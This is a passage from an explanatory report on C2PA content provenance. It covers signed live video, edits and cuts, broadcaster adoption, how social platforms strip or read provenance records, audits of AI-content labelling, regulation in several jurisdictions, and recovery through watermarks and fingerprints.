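4. When the session key expires, the broadcaster sends a new initialization segment with a new key.

The broadcaster can keep its long-term key away from the live equipment, and a thief who copied a session key could use it only until it expired.

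The sequence numbers are necessary because someone could alter a broadcast without altering any segment, for example by dropping one to remove a sentence or by repeating an earlier one. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes software that reports duplicates, gaps and segments in the wrong order. The software cannot tell whether an attacker removed a missing segment or a bad connection lost it. The sample code also skips any segment that has no signed message. If an attacker replaced a signed segment with an unsigned one, the next signed segment would reveal a gap in the numbering, but an unsigned segment added between two signed ones would leave no gap. Video players therefore need to show viewers when a segment is unsigned.

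Session keys also save bandwidth. *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (Ramos-Chávez, Raad and colleagues, 2026) reports that its proof of concept added 0.56% to the bandwidth, compared with about 5% in earlier work that put a manifest in every segment, for streams below 1.5 megabits per second. At 1.5 megabits per second, 5% of a two-second segment is roughly 19,000 bytes. The figures come from separate experiments and don't give an exact ratio, but a large saving is plausible because most of a manifest stays the same from one segment to the next.

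Irdeto says that the session-key method needs no changes to video codecs or to the playlists that the main streaming systems use, and that older players ignore the extra data. Software for the method already exists. Norsk, a live-production product, offers both methods in its *C2paSigningSettings interface* and by default puts a manifest in every segment. The software company Qualabs, which worked with Google and C2PA's live-video group on the new rules, has built a demonstration in which the player shows a pass or fail for each segment and keeps playing either way. Qualabs warns that it is not ready for production.

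### Clips, sound and cuts

A television report on the flood might contain the phone's video, an unsigned clip from a resident's drone, part of the mayor's press conference, and a reporter's narration. C2PA calls the result a composed asset. If the editor starts from an empty project, the editing program lists each clip as an ingredient with a "placed" action. As with a photo collage, an ingredient without a manifest doesn't count as a failure, so the finished report can pass every check even though the drone footage has no signed record of its origin.

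C2PA has standard actions for many video edits, including "trimmed" for removing a stretch of time, "dubbed" for changing the sound, and "changedSpeed" for slowing down or speeding up a track. The editing program can attach an action to part of the timeline, to one track, or to an area of the picture. For example, it could record that it reduced noise on the second track between 12 and 20 seconds. It can also mark which part of an ingredient the editor used. For live video, it can give a range in clock time, such as everything from 10:00 onwards.

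These details are optional, and a program may record only that it "edited" the video. It can declare that its list of actions is complete, but without that declaration a reader may assume the program made other changes too. The time it gives for each action is unverified, unlike the signed timestamp on the manifest.

A validator cannot check the timeline. If the manifest lists the phone's video as the source for the first 12 seconds, the validator can't confirm this by comparing the finished video with the phone's hashes, as with the cropped photograph. The viewer has to trust the editing program about which clip went where.

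Sound also needs protection, because a new voice can reverse the meaning of unaltered pictures. The hard binding covers the sound tracks, and in a fragmented video each one has its own Merkle tree, so a player can detect a replacement made after signing. But C2PA lets the signer decide whether to protect caption tracks. If the signer leaves them out, someone could change the subtitles of a foreign-language interview without causing a validation failure.

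Cuts are harder to deal with. Suppose the mayor says, "People claim that we knew the dam would fail. That is false." An editor keeps only "we knew the dam would fail". The camera recorded every remaining frame, and the mayor spoke every word. The manifest accurately lists the clip as trimmed, but it would list the same action if the editor had only removed ten seconds of silence before the speech.

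The manifest could include the time range the editor removed, which would show where the cut was but not what the mayor said there. A viewer could learn that only by watching the full recording, if the newsroom had published it. In C2PA, a manifest whose only actions are publishing, transcoding and repackaging amounts to a statement by the signer that nothing editorial changed. This would help a broadcaster that released the whole press conference, but almost every news report contains cuts.

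### Cameras and broadcasters

Sony's PXW-Z300, from 2025, was the first camcorder to support C2PA, according to 小寺, who covered an October 2026 summit on media provenance in Tokyo. Sony has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless cameras and to its Cinema Line. Earlier, Sony and the BBC's research department had made a demonstration video about checking footage from C2PA devices. Advanced Television's *BBC R&D, Sony collaborate on C2PA compliant standards* describes this as one of the first tests of the standard on video.

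Newsrooms can therefore film signed footage, but many would struggle to keep the record through editing. 小寺 reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialised news-editing programs do not, and that broadcasters' asset managers, video servers and encoders also need to support it. The aim is an unbroken record from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, which broadcasters call "glass to glass".

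Sony and Reuters have shown how more of this chain could work. *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* (Priestley, 2026) reports that their system combines C2PA with TAMS, an open interface for storing media in pieces that editors can find by time. This lets editors start work on footage soon after a camera records it. The partners say the record continues through editing, packaging and distribution, but the system they exhibited was a demonstration.

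France Télévisions was the first broadcaster to adopt C2PA systematically every day, according to Rat (2025) in *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA*. Rat is the broadcaster's director of technology and AI, so this is the company's own account. The signature on its daily news programme identifies who published the file, but does not by itself show where each clip came from.

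Other projects are at an earlier stage. Agence France-Presse is working with the media software company Dalet to add C2PA to the encoding and delivery of news video, so that broadcasters can verify what they receive. The partners plan to complete a proof of concept in the first quarter of 2027, according to *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* (久遠, 2026). At the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, the test version launched in July 2026 covers photographs first, with audio and video to follow. BBC Media Action paid for two signing cameras, both for photographs.

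Technical bodies are also still working out what the industry needs. In November 2026, SMPTE, which sets standards for film and television, published an engineering report that identifies requirements and possible future standards (Priestley, 2026, *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*).

The live-video methods in C2PA version 2.3 add boxes to MP4 segments. C2PA presents them as suitable for both broadcasting and streaming, but over-the-air digital television generally uses other packaging, so a broadcaster that converts a signed stream for transmission loses the record unless it has another way to carry it. Television sets would also need software to read and check the record. Video-coding engineers have developed signatures that sit inside the compressed video and so depend less on the packaging, but broadcasters and manufacturers would still have to adopt them. 小寺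 reports that broadcasters in Japan cannot yet carry C2PA records in their signals. A programme there could be signed from the camera to the transmitter and still reach the television with no record.

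## What happens to the record when a file is uploaded and reposted

The newspaper's copy of the flood photograph carries three signed manifests and passes every check. The stranger who wants people to think the flood happened this morning saves that copy and uploads it to a social network. The copy's two-year-old timestamps would show that the caption is false, but they usually don't reach the people who see the post.

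### From upload to feed

Platforms publish few details of how they process uploads, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The app sends the file to the platform. Some apps shrink pictures on the phone first, so the record may be gone before the platform's servers receive anything.
2. A server reads the file's format, dimensions and some of its metadata. It may also look for a C2PA manifest, a watermark, or an ordinary metadata field that marks the picture as AI-generated.
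3. The server decodes the picture into pixels and compresses it again at several sizes, such as a thumbnail, a feed version and a full-screen version. This is transcoding. If the upload is a video, the server also cuts it into short segments at several quality levels.
4. The platform stores the new copies and sends each viewer's app the one that suits its screen and connection. The original may stay in storage, but viewers rarely receive it.

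The third step usually removes the manifest, even if nobody intends it to. Decoding a JPEG produces a grid of colours with no place for a manifest, and compressing that grid creates a new file. The new file includes the manifest only if a developer has written code to copy it.

If the platform copied the newspaper's manifest unchanged into the new copies, a validator would report a mismatch, because the manifest's hard binding matches the bytes of the newspaper's file and the new copies have different bytes. An authentic photograph would then look as if someone had tampered with it. To serve a transcoded copy with a valid record, the platform has to sign a new manifest.

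Ordinary websites lose records in the same way. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by the software developer Tim Bray, shows a signed photograph of a shopping mall. The small version on the page has no record, but the larger version that opens with a click does. Bray struggled to find even this one example of a photograph that was made entirely with off-the-shelf products and still had its credentials. He blames social media and professional publishing software, which together deliver nearly every photograph online and routinely strip the metadata.

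### Kept, read or ignored

A platform can both support Content Credentials and strip them, because it can read a file's record, act on it, and still leave it out of the copies it serves.

| What the platform does with the record | What viewers see | What a downloaded copy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | The record, if the app displays it | A record that any validator can check |
| Reads it, then deletes it | A label, or nothing | No record from the original file |
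| Ignores it | Nothing from the record | No record from the original file |

A platform may read a record before deleting it. If the record says that an AI system made the video, the platform's software might store that fact in a database and label the post. Viewers then have to trust the label, because they can't check the signature or see who signed the record, when they signed it, or what edits followed. The label is also attached to the post rather than the file, so it doesn't carry over when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

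An outsider often can't tell whether a platform ignored a record or read it without showing anything. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The platforms' own descriptions don't make this clear. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube name C2PA metadata among the signals they use to detect AI media, Instagram refers more loosely to industry-standard signals, and X names no method.

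Most of these systems check the record only for statements about AI. If the stranger uploads the flood photograph, such a system finds none, adds no label, and discards the timestamps that would have contradicted the caption. YouTube is a partial exception because it can also label footage captured with a camera.

### Why platforms discard metadata

Platforms were removing metadata long before C2PA existed, mainly to save bandwidth and protect their users' privacy.

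Removing the manifest store saves a meaningful amount of data for small pictures but very little for longer videos. The example store used earlier was 60,000 bytes, larger than many thumbnails in a feed. If a billion people viewed one picture, sending that store with every copy would add 60 terabytes of traffic. The same store would add less than 0.02% to the size of a 375-megabyte, ten-minute video.

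Even for pictures, a platform could avoid most of the extra bandwidth by keeping the record on a server and sending viewers only its address. It makes sense to leave the full record out of thumbnails to save bandwidth, but that is a poor reason to discard it altogether.

Privacy is the better argument for removing metadata. A phone may write the coordinates of someone's home into every picture taken there, and many people who post such pictures don't know the coordinates are there. Removing all metadata protects them even if they do nothing. A manifest can expose the same coordinates, and the World Privacy Forum warns that products implementing C2PA could override its privacy protections.

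A platform that passed on every manifest unchanged would therefore expose some users. It could instead use the redaction procedure described earlier to remove the location and keep the signer, the time and the list of edits. That takes more work than deleting the whole manifest, and the platform has to do it correctly for every file.

Transcoding also has a security benefit. An uploaded file may contain data designed to exploit a flaw in the viewer's software, but the transcoded file contains only what the platform's encoder wrote.

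### What it takes to keep a record

The simplest way to keep a record is to serve the original file. This works for a download button or a file-sharing service, but a phone on a slow connection can't load a feed full of originals.

A platform could also keep the original file's manifest on its servers and display the manifest's contents beside the post. Viewers would see the signer and the history, and the platform could report that the record was valid when the file arrived. But the hash in that manifest would match only the original file and not the copy on viewers' screens, so they couldn't check the record themselves unless the platform also let them download the original.

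The most complete solution is for the platform to sign a new manifest with the uploaded file as the parent, as the newspaper's publishing software did. The new record should list the transcoding and anything else the platform's app did, such as adding a filter or music.

A platform that signs the resized copies it makes would need a separate hard binding for every size of a picture, and signing keys on its transcoding servers. It would also have to pass the Conformance Program before validators recognised its signature from the official trust list.

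Large companies are able to preserve origin records. Cloudflare, whose network delivers images for many websites, introduced support for preserving Content Credentials in February 2025. TikTok already writes C2PA records into files at scale. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts from TikTok, the files consistently carried a signal of TikTok's own AI label, both in ordinary metadata and in a C2PA record, but most of the original signals were gone. TikTok was apparently replacing the uploaded file's history with its own statement, although it could have added the statement to that history.

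*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, recommends that social platforms and editing tools preserve manifests to reduce this kind of loss. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. He is probably right about reading a manifest and showing a label, which several platforms already do, but signing every copy of every upload is a larger job. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, told Indicator that companies with genuine technical obstacles should name them specifically so that others can help. Until they do, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is struggling with the work or neglecting it.

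### Screenshots, screen recordings and messages

Even a platform that preserved every record would receive many files that had already lost theirs. A screenshot is a new picture of whatever the screen was showing, which may include parts of several files as well as buttons and captions. The phone doesn't normally copy a manifest from any of those files. A screen recording of a video normally loses the record in the same way. Photographing the screen with another device also loses the record, and no change to the first device's software can prevent that.

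A missing record is weak evidence of deception, because people can use any of these methods for reasons other than hiding a file's origin. Someone might take a screenshot because an app has no download button, or because it is the quickest way to send a picture to a friend.

Messaging apps handle files differently, and sometimes the handling varies within one app. WhatsApp compresses a picture sent as a photo but delivers one sent as a document unchanged. The phone's manifest arrives intact if the photographer sends the flood picture to the newspaper as a document, but if it is sent as a photo, the newspaper gets a smaller picture that it can't trace back to the phone.

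In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants' devices can read the messages, so the company's servers can't inspect a picture's manifest or sign a new one. The sender's app would have to do this before encrypting the picture, or the recipient's app would have to check the manifest when the picture arrives.

### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora generator for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and confirmed that the video's Content Credentials named Sora and OpenAI. The newspaper then posted the video on eight large social platforms using the default settings.

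None of the eight platforms tested kept the record on the video or let users see it. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which they had to click to find in the video's description. This is consistent with YouTube reading the record and then deleting it, although the test couldn't show which signal produced the notice. The other seven either ignored the record or read it without telling anyone.

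TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so they broke no specific commitment when an AI video went unlabeled.

A test of a single clip can't show how results vary between generators, file types or phones. But the finding that none of the eight kept the record probably applies to many other files, because a transcoder that drops Sora's manifests would normally drop a camera's too.

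### Repeated audits of AI labels

In a larger test at about the same time, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, labelling 55% of them. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators.

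In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The results depended on the platform, how the file was made, and which device was used to upload it. The effect of the device suggests that some of the loss or misreading happens in the app, before the platform's servers process the file.

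IPTC explained much of the variation by comparing the metadata each generator wrote with the metadata each platform read. OpenAI and Google put their statements about AI inside C2PA manifests but used different versions of the specification. Meta put its statement in an ordinary metadata field that IPTC defines and attached no C2PA manifest.

LinkedIn apparently read C2PA but not the IPTC field, and it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI but missed Meta's images. In these cases, an intact record was useless because the platform's software checked for a different one. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. This would be an easy improvement, though IPTC also has an interest in wider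 use of its own field.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten generators on 21 September 2026. They asked each one for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some generators could produce only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube, using a new account on each platform. They looked for labels after 24 hours.

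The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled by 22 September 2026 in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

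The opening summary of Rijsbosch and colleagues' paper describes the 61% as the labelling rate for content with standard provenance signals, but it includes two files from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark. Without them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). They labelled 28 of the 38 uploads from generators that attach C2PA records (74%) and 6 of the 14 from generators that use only ordinary metadata (43%). The C2PA record may have helped, but the two groups contain different generators and the numbers are small.

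Results varied by generator. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled nothing from OpenAI, even though those files carried a C2PA record and two kinds of watermark. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in Indicator's March audit, so either its system had changed since then or OpenAI's files had. The files may have differed because the September video came from a tool for developers.

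YouTube also labelled the Luma video, which had no machine-readable signal. YouTube may have recognised the clip using an internal detection system it introduced in May 2026. So a label doesn't prove that a platform read a provenance record.

After recording the labels, the researchers downloaded posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals seemed to be missing, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. Some YouTube downloads contained C2PA data. The platforms had become better at reading the signals since the Washington Post's test, but they still deleted most of them.

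### Comparing the results

Labelling has probably improved, since Indicator used broadly similar methods twice and found improvement on four of its five platforms. But the size of the improvement can't be worked out from the figures, so the rise from 33% to Indicator's higher scores in March and then to 61% doesn't establish that labelling nearly doubled in a year.

The audits covered different platforms and used files from different generators. Indicator included LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did well, while Rijsbosch and colleagues included X, which did badly. LinkedIn will score poorly in an audit that uses many Meta images and perfectly in one that uses only OpenAI's files. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may reflect a better system, a different selection of files, or both.

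The samples also differ in size. In September, a single video could change YouTube's score by 12.5 percentage points. The September results also counted labels that viewers could find only by opening the post's description, so most viewers of a labelled post might not have seen the label.

All these tests also used files that the auditors had left intact. In ordinary use, people crop, edit and repost AI media before it reaches a given platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand. Among those they found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, their term for generated or manipulated media that could pass as real. Only 14, or 33%, had a platform label. The people who posted the videos may have added some of those labels, so the share that platforms recognised by themselves could be lower. The researchers counted only posts with clear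 signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing deepfakes.

None of the audits tested whether a genuine picture's record survives, which is what matters most for the flood photograph. They all used AI media, and most measured labeling. Labeling is a poor guide to whether records survive, because a platform could label every AI video correctly by reading watermarks and still delete the manifest of every photograph taken with a camera, or preserve every manifest and label nothing. The closest evidence comes from the downloads by the Washington Post and by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which suggest that camera records would fare badly. Measuring this directly would require uploading signed photographs and videos from several cameras, downloading the copies that viewers receive, and running them through a validator.

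### How losses build up

A file may pass through an editing program, a website, a social network and a messaging app before someone asks where it came from. Suppose that each step keeps the record 60% of the time. This is an invented figure, not a measured one. If the steps are independent, the share of files that still have their record after n steps is 0.6ⁿ:

- after one step, 60%
- after two steps, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
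- after three steps, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, or about 22%

For 90% of files to keep their record through three steps, each step would have to keep about 97%. Real steps aren't fully independent, so if the same few apps handle a file every time and they preserve records, its record will be much more likely to survive than the formula predicts. But a single step that always drops the record reduces the survival rate to zero, and all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test were steps of this kind.

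In *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a June 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, Locker, Heitzenrater and Helmus argued that provenance works only if every part of the chain supports it. A liar can also exploit a broken chain by stripping the record from a genuine recording and then calling the recording a fabrication.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering missing records. Treating a missing record as suspicious would work only in a stable, fairly centralised environment where services widely preserve manifests and people don't try to defeat the system, but people who spread deceptive media often do try.

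The loss of records when files are reposted is a strong objection to using C2PA to expose fakes, but a weaker one to using it to prove that a picture is real. A newspaper can keep its signed original and show it to anyone who doubts a stripped copy. The record has to stay intact from the camera to the newspaper, but reposted copies don't need to carry it, as long as someone thinks to look for the original.

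C2PA's public statements largely accept that adoption is the weak point. C2PA says that adopting its specifications is voluntary and that many companies will build products on them. When the Washington Post asked about its results, Andrew Jenks, then executive chair of C2PA, replied that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep "evolving our approaches". Parsons told Indicator that platforms would display more of the data "in the coming months", and the March audit partly confirmed this. Neither Jenks nor Parsons gave a date for preserving the data, which is a separate step from displaying it.

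A file can also lack a record before it is uploaded. In October 2025, the version of Sora for developers attached no Content Credentials, according to the Washington Post. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta's AI tool apparently didn't attach them either, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Those who use such systems to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did so, unless they are individuals acting in a purely personal capacity.

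These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The law firm Philip Lee gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for machine-readable marking, but Rijsbosch and colleagues say the extra four months applied only to systems already on the market. Both dates have now passed.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories agree to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and can add fingerprinting or logging. The code doesn't mention C2PA by name, but IPTC (2026) argues that no other technology meets the code's description of signed and timestamped metadata. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories also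 agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool for detecting them.

These are duties for the companies that make AI systems and the people who use them. They don't require a social network to keep the marks on the files it receives.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so but doesn't make it compulsory. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on elections also recommend that a label stay on a post when other users share it on the same platform. A platform could follow that recommendation fully and still serve every file without a manifest.

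### China, India and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require generators to add a hidden label, which identifies the provider, to the file's metadata. In many cases they must add a visible or audible label too. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must show a more cautious label. Platforms then add their own name or code to the metadata. The measures forbid anyone to delete, alter or forge the labels maliciously, but don't require C2PA's signatures.

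India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. A service that lets people create synthetic media must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier, and it may not help anyone remove these. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label synthetic content.

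The European, Chinese and Indian rules all concern artificial media. None of them would protect the record of a genuine photograph.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and at first covered only generators. AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must now put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, identifying the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also provide a free tool for detecting the disclosure.

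Platforms' duties under the California statute begin on 1 January 2027, not in 2026 as The Washington Post reported in October 2025. The duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These companies must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and tell them when it reliably indicates that an AI system made the content or that a camera captured it. As far as technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip the data or its signature. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must also give users the option of recording such data.

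The law protects information about the device or system, but not information that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. A platform could therefore keep the model of the photographer's phone but redact the photographer's name and location.

The words "knowingly" and "technically feasible" leave companies some room to argue. A platform might say that its transcoder drops manifests automatically and that nobody chose to remove them. But after a year of published audits, it would have difficulty claiming it didn't know this was happening.

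## Recovering a lost record with watermarks and fingerprints

The stranger's copy of the flood photograph has no manifest, but it still shows the picture the newspaper published. C2PA's soft bindings use the picture itself to find the missing record. One kind is an invisible watermark, which the newspaper's software adds to the pixels before publication. The other is a fingerprint, which software computes from the picture's appearance and compares with a database. Both can work after a platform has deleted the manifest, but only if somebody stored a copy beforehand.

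C2PA keeps a list of methods that developers should choose from. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that the list had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints in September 2026. A reader's software can look up a picture only if it supports the method the publisher used.

### Looking up a watermark

A watermark encoder, usually a neural network, changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A matching decoder reads those changes as a string of bits. TrustMark, an image watermark, writes 100 bits, of which 61 hold an identifier and 35 help the decoder correct errors. The 61 bits allow more than two billion billion identifiers, each of which can point to a stored manifest.

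The newspaper's software would do the following before publication:

1. It picks an unused identifier and writes it into the pixels of the web version.
2. It builds the manifest, with an assertion that names the watermarking method and the identifier. It computes the hard binding after adding the watermark, because the watermark changes the file's bytes.
3. It signs the manifest and sends a copy to a manifest repository, an online database that files the copy under the identifier.

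If a reader's software finds no manifest in the stranger's post, it can run the decoder and send the identifier to one or more repositories through a standard C2PA interface. A repository returns either the newest manifest or the whole manifest store. The software then checks the signatures and shows the history, including the two-year-old timestamps.

Someone could copy the newspaper's watermark onto a different picture, and the lookup would then return the newspaper's record for it. To catch this, C2PA suggests that the signer also store a fingerprint in the manifest. The reader's software computes the fingerprint of the picture on the screen and compares it with the stored one.

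A lookup can also help when a file still has a manifest. If the stranger replaced the newspaper's manifest with a new one signed today, a suspicious picture editor could search for other records of the image and find the older timestamps.

### Matching a fingerprint

Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, so an archive can use it for photographs published decades ago. PDQ, a fingerprint from Meta, reduces a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values, measures the broad patterns of light and dark, and records the result as 256 bits. Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, which isn't true of cryptographic hashes, so software can compare two PDQ fingerprints by counting the bits that differ. One video system based on PDQ treats two frames as a match if at most 31 bits differ. Newer methods use a neural network to turn the picture into a longer list of numbers.

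The newspaper stores the fingerprint with the manifest in a database. The reader's software computes the fingerprint of the stranger's copy, and the service searches the database for the closest entries and returns their manifests. C2PA recommends showing these results to the user for manual review because the matching is approximate.

Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that computing PDQ fingerprints for a million images costs about $1.29. Manual review costs more, because someone has to look at the candidates and the service has to store pictures for comparison.

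A publisher that uses both methods must add the watermark first and compute the fingerprint from the watermarked version, because watermarking can change the fingerprint. ISCC, the only open standard among the fingerprints on C2PA's list that covers several kinds of media, is especially sensitive to watermarking. In the same benchmark, adding a watermark changed the ISCC codes of 62% of images so much that they no longer matched their originals.

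### What a recovered manifest proves

The recovered manifest's signature still shows that the newspaper's software signed the record. But its hard binding won't match the stranger's copy, because the platform has compressed the picture again. So the reader knows where the picture came from, but not whether somebody altered it after the newspaper's software signed the record.

Soft bindings can't settle this, because they have to tolerate changes to work. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 test files from 500 registered images by editing between 1% and 25% of the picture. One fingerprint, SSCD, still ranked the right original first for 98% of them. If someone pasted a body into the flood scene, the lookup could well return the newspaper's genuine record.

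The reader therefore needs to see the original, or at least the thumbnail in the manifest. If the repository keeps the original, software can line up the two pictures and highlight the differences. In the benchmark, a standard alignment method worked for about 96% of the edited images. Replaced text was the easiest change to locate, and areas an AI tool had filled in were the hardest.

### Who keeps the records

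No single organisation runs a repository for all C2PA manifests. C2PA gives the example of a repository maintained by a consortium of news providers that readers search through a browser extension. A company could also keep a repository for its own output. Storing a manifest is optional, and C2PA recommends that repositories let creators remove or redact records, or choose which ones the public can search. A lookup may therefore fail because the creator withdrew the record.

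If a repository closes, the watermark remains in every copy of the picture, but its identifier no longer leads to a manifest. The newspaper could give its saved manifests to another repository, provided the new one accepted the old identifiers and readers' software was set up to search it. A fingerprint database can be harder to replace. If the new service uses a different method, it needs the original pictures to compute new fingerprints, because it can't convert the old ones.

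*Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft report, lists how to run manifest stores as an open research question, including whether they should be centralised or decentralised. It also notes that a manifest may appear to be missing only because the registry took too long to respond. A reader who gets no answer can't tell whether the repository has closed or is responding slowly.

Stored fingerprints also raise a privacy problem. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct small pictures from fingerprints alone, and the results often showed the colours, layout and type of object in the original images. They recommend keeping raw fingerprints on the server and publishing only versions scrambled with a secret key.

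### How well the signals survive in images

Kazempourradi and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of the two methods. They work for a company that makes provenance software but developed none of the methods tested. They applied 14 kinds of ordinary processing to 85 watermarked images and measured how many bits the decoder read correctly. A decoder that guesses gets about 50% right.

| Watermark | Bits correct after JPEG compression (quality 75) | Bits correct after a crop to a quarter of the area |
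|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-Q | 100% | 51% |
| Video Seal | 99.7% | 50% |
| PixelSeal | 98.8% | 83% |
| WAM | At least 99.4% | 96% |

All four also survived resizing to half the original width and height. Cropping was much harder to survive, and TrustMark failed even when the crop kept 70% of each side.

A lookup can fail even when most of the bits are correct, because one wrong bit produces a different identifier. After JPEG compression, the decoder recovered all 256 of PixelSeal's bits in only 32% of images at the strength shown in the table. TrustMark's error correction recovered the identifier every time.

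To test fingerprints, the researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs and searched it with copies altered in 35 ways. They set each method to accept no more than about one false match in ten million comparisons.

| Fingerprint | Altered copies correctly identified | Correct original ranked first after a crop to 70% of each side |
|---|---|---|
| ISCC (64-bit) | 43% | 12% |
| PDQ | 50% | 0% |
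| DINOv2-S | 61% | 91% |
| SSCD | 71% | 98% |

Nearly every method withstood compression and resizing. SSCD did best of these four, but its creators trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use, so a commercial service can't adopt it as is.

Results for screenshots depend on whether the screenshot shows only the picture or also the page around it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, simulated a screenshot by shrinking a picture to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. PixelSeal's decoder still read at least 90% of the bits in each of 500 images. Kazempourradi and colleagues placed the picture inside a larger screen layout, as in a screenshot of a social media post. The best fingerprint then ranked the right original first in only 18% of cases, and TrustMark failed too. Many people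 share screenshots like this, with the caption and buttons around the picture. The lookup would probably work better if the reader or the software first cropped the screenshot to the picture.

Using both methods helps only modestly, because they often fail on the same files. TrustMark identified 62% of the altered copies, DINOv2-S identified 61%, and at least one of them identified 69%.

These averages also depend on which alterations the researchers chose. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define the durability of a signal as

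D = Pr(the signal is readable after sharing | it was readable before)

where the probability covers the routes that files actually take. A benchmark that counts a 90-degree rotation as heavily as JPEG compression doesn't measure this. On a platform that only resizes and compresses, the survival rate could be well above 62%, and among people who mostly share screenshots it could be close to zero.

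### How well the signals survive in video

Video compression is harder for watermarks to survive. A codec such as H.264 stores many frames as differences from neighbouring frames and discards faint detail, where a watermark usually sits. *COVER* (2026), which proposes a watermark designed around codecs, describes compression as a remaining gap even though almost every real video is compressed. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that researchers still rarely test image watermarks against real video codecs.

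The available tests are small. Kazempourradi and colleagues compressed six 2.5-second clips with a common H.264 setting. At default strength, PixelSeal and Video Seal each fell below the researchers' threshold of 95% correct bits on one clip. Doubling the strength fixed this but made the pictures noticeably worse. Increasing it further made Video Seal less reliable, because the codec damaged the stronger pattern too.

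*Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on three clips after ordinary H.264 compression and after shrinking the frames by half and restoring them to their original size. With heavier compression, the decoder could verify only one clip. Cropping reduced the results almost to chance, but a variant that first estimated how the frame had moved succeeded on all three clips after a crop to 90% and on two after a crop to 80%.

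In a larger experiment with 120 five-second clips, software that was given the expected Video Seal identifier confirmed it in 92% of cases across 24 kinds of alteration, including crops, rotations and added borders. Recovering an unknown identifier from the same clips would be much harder, since Video Seal has no error correction and compression usually damages at least one of its 256 bits. The result is encouraging for checking a suspected source but doesn't show how often a lookup would succeed.

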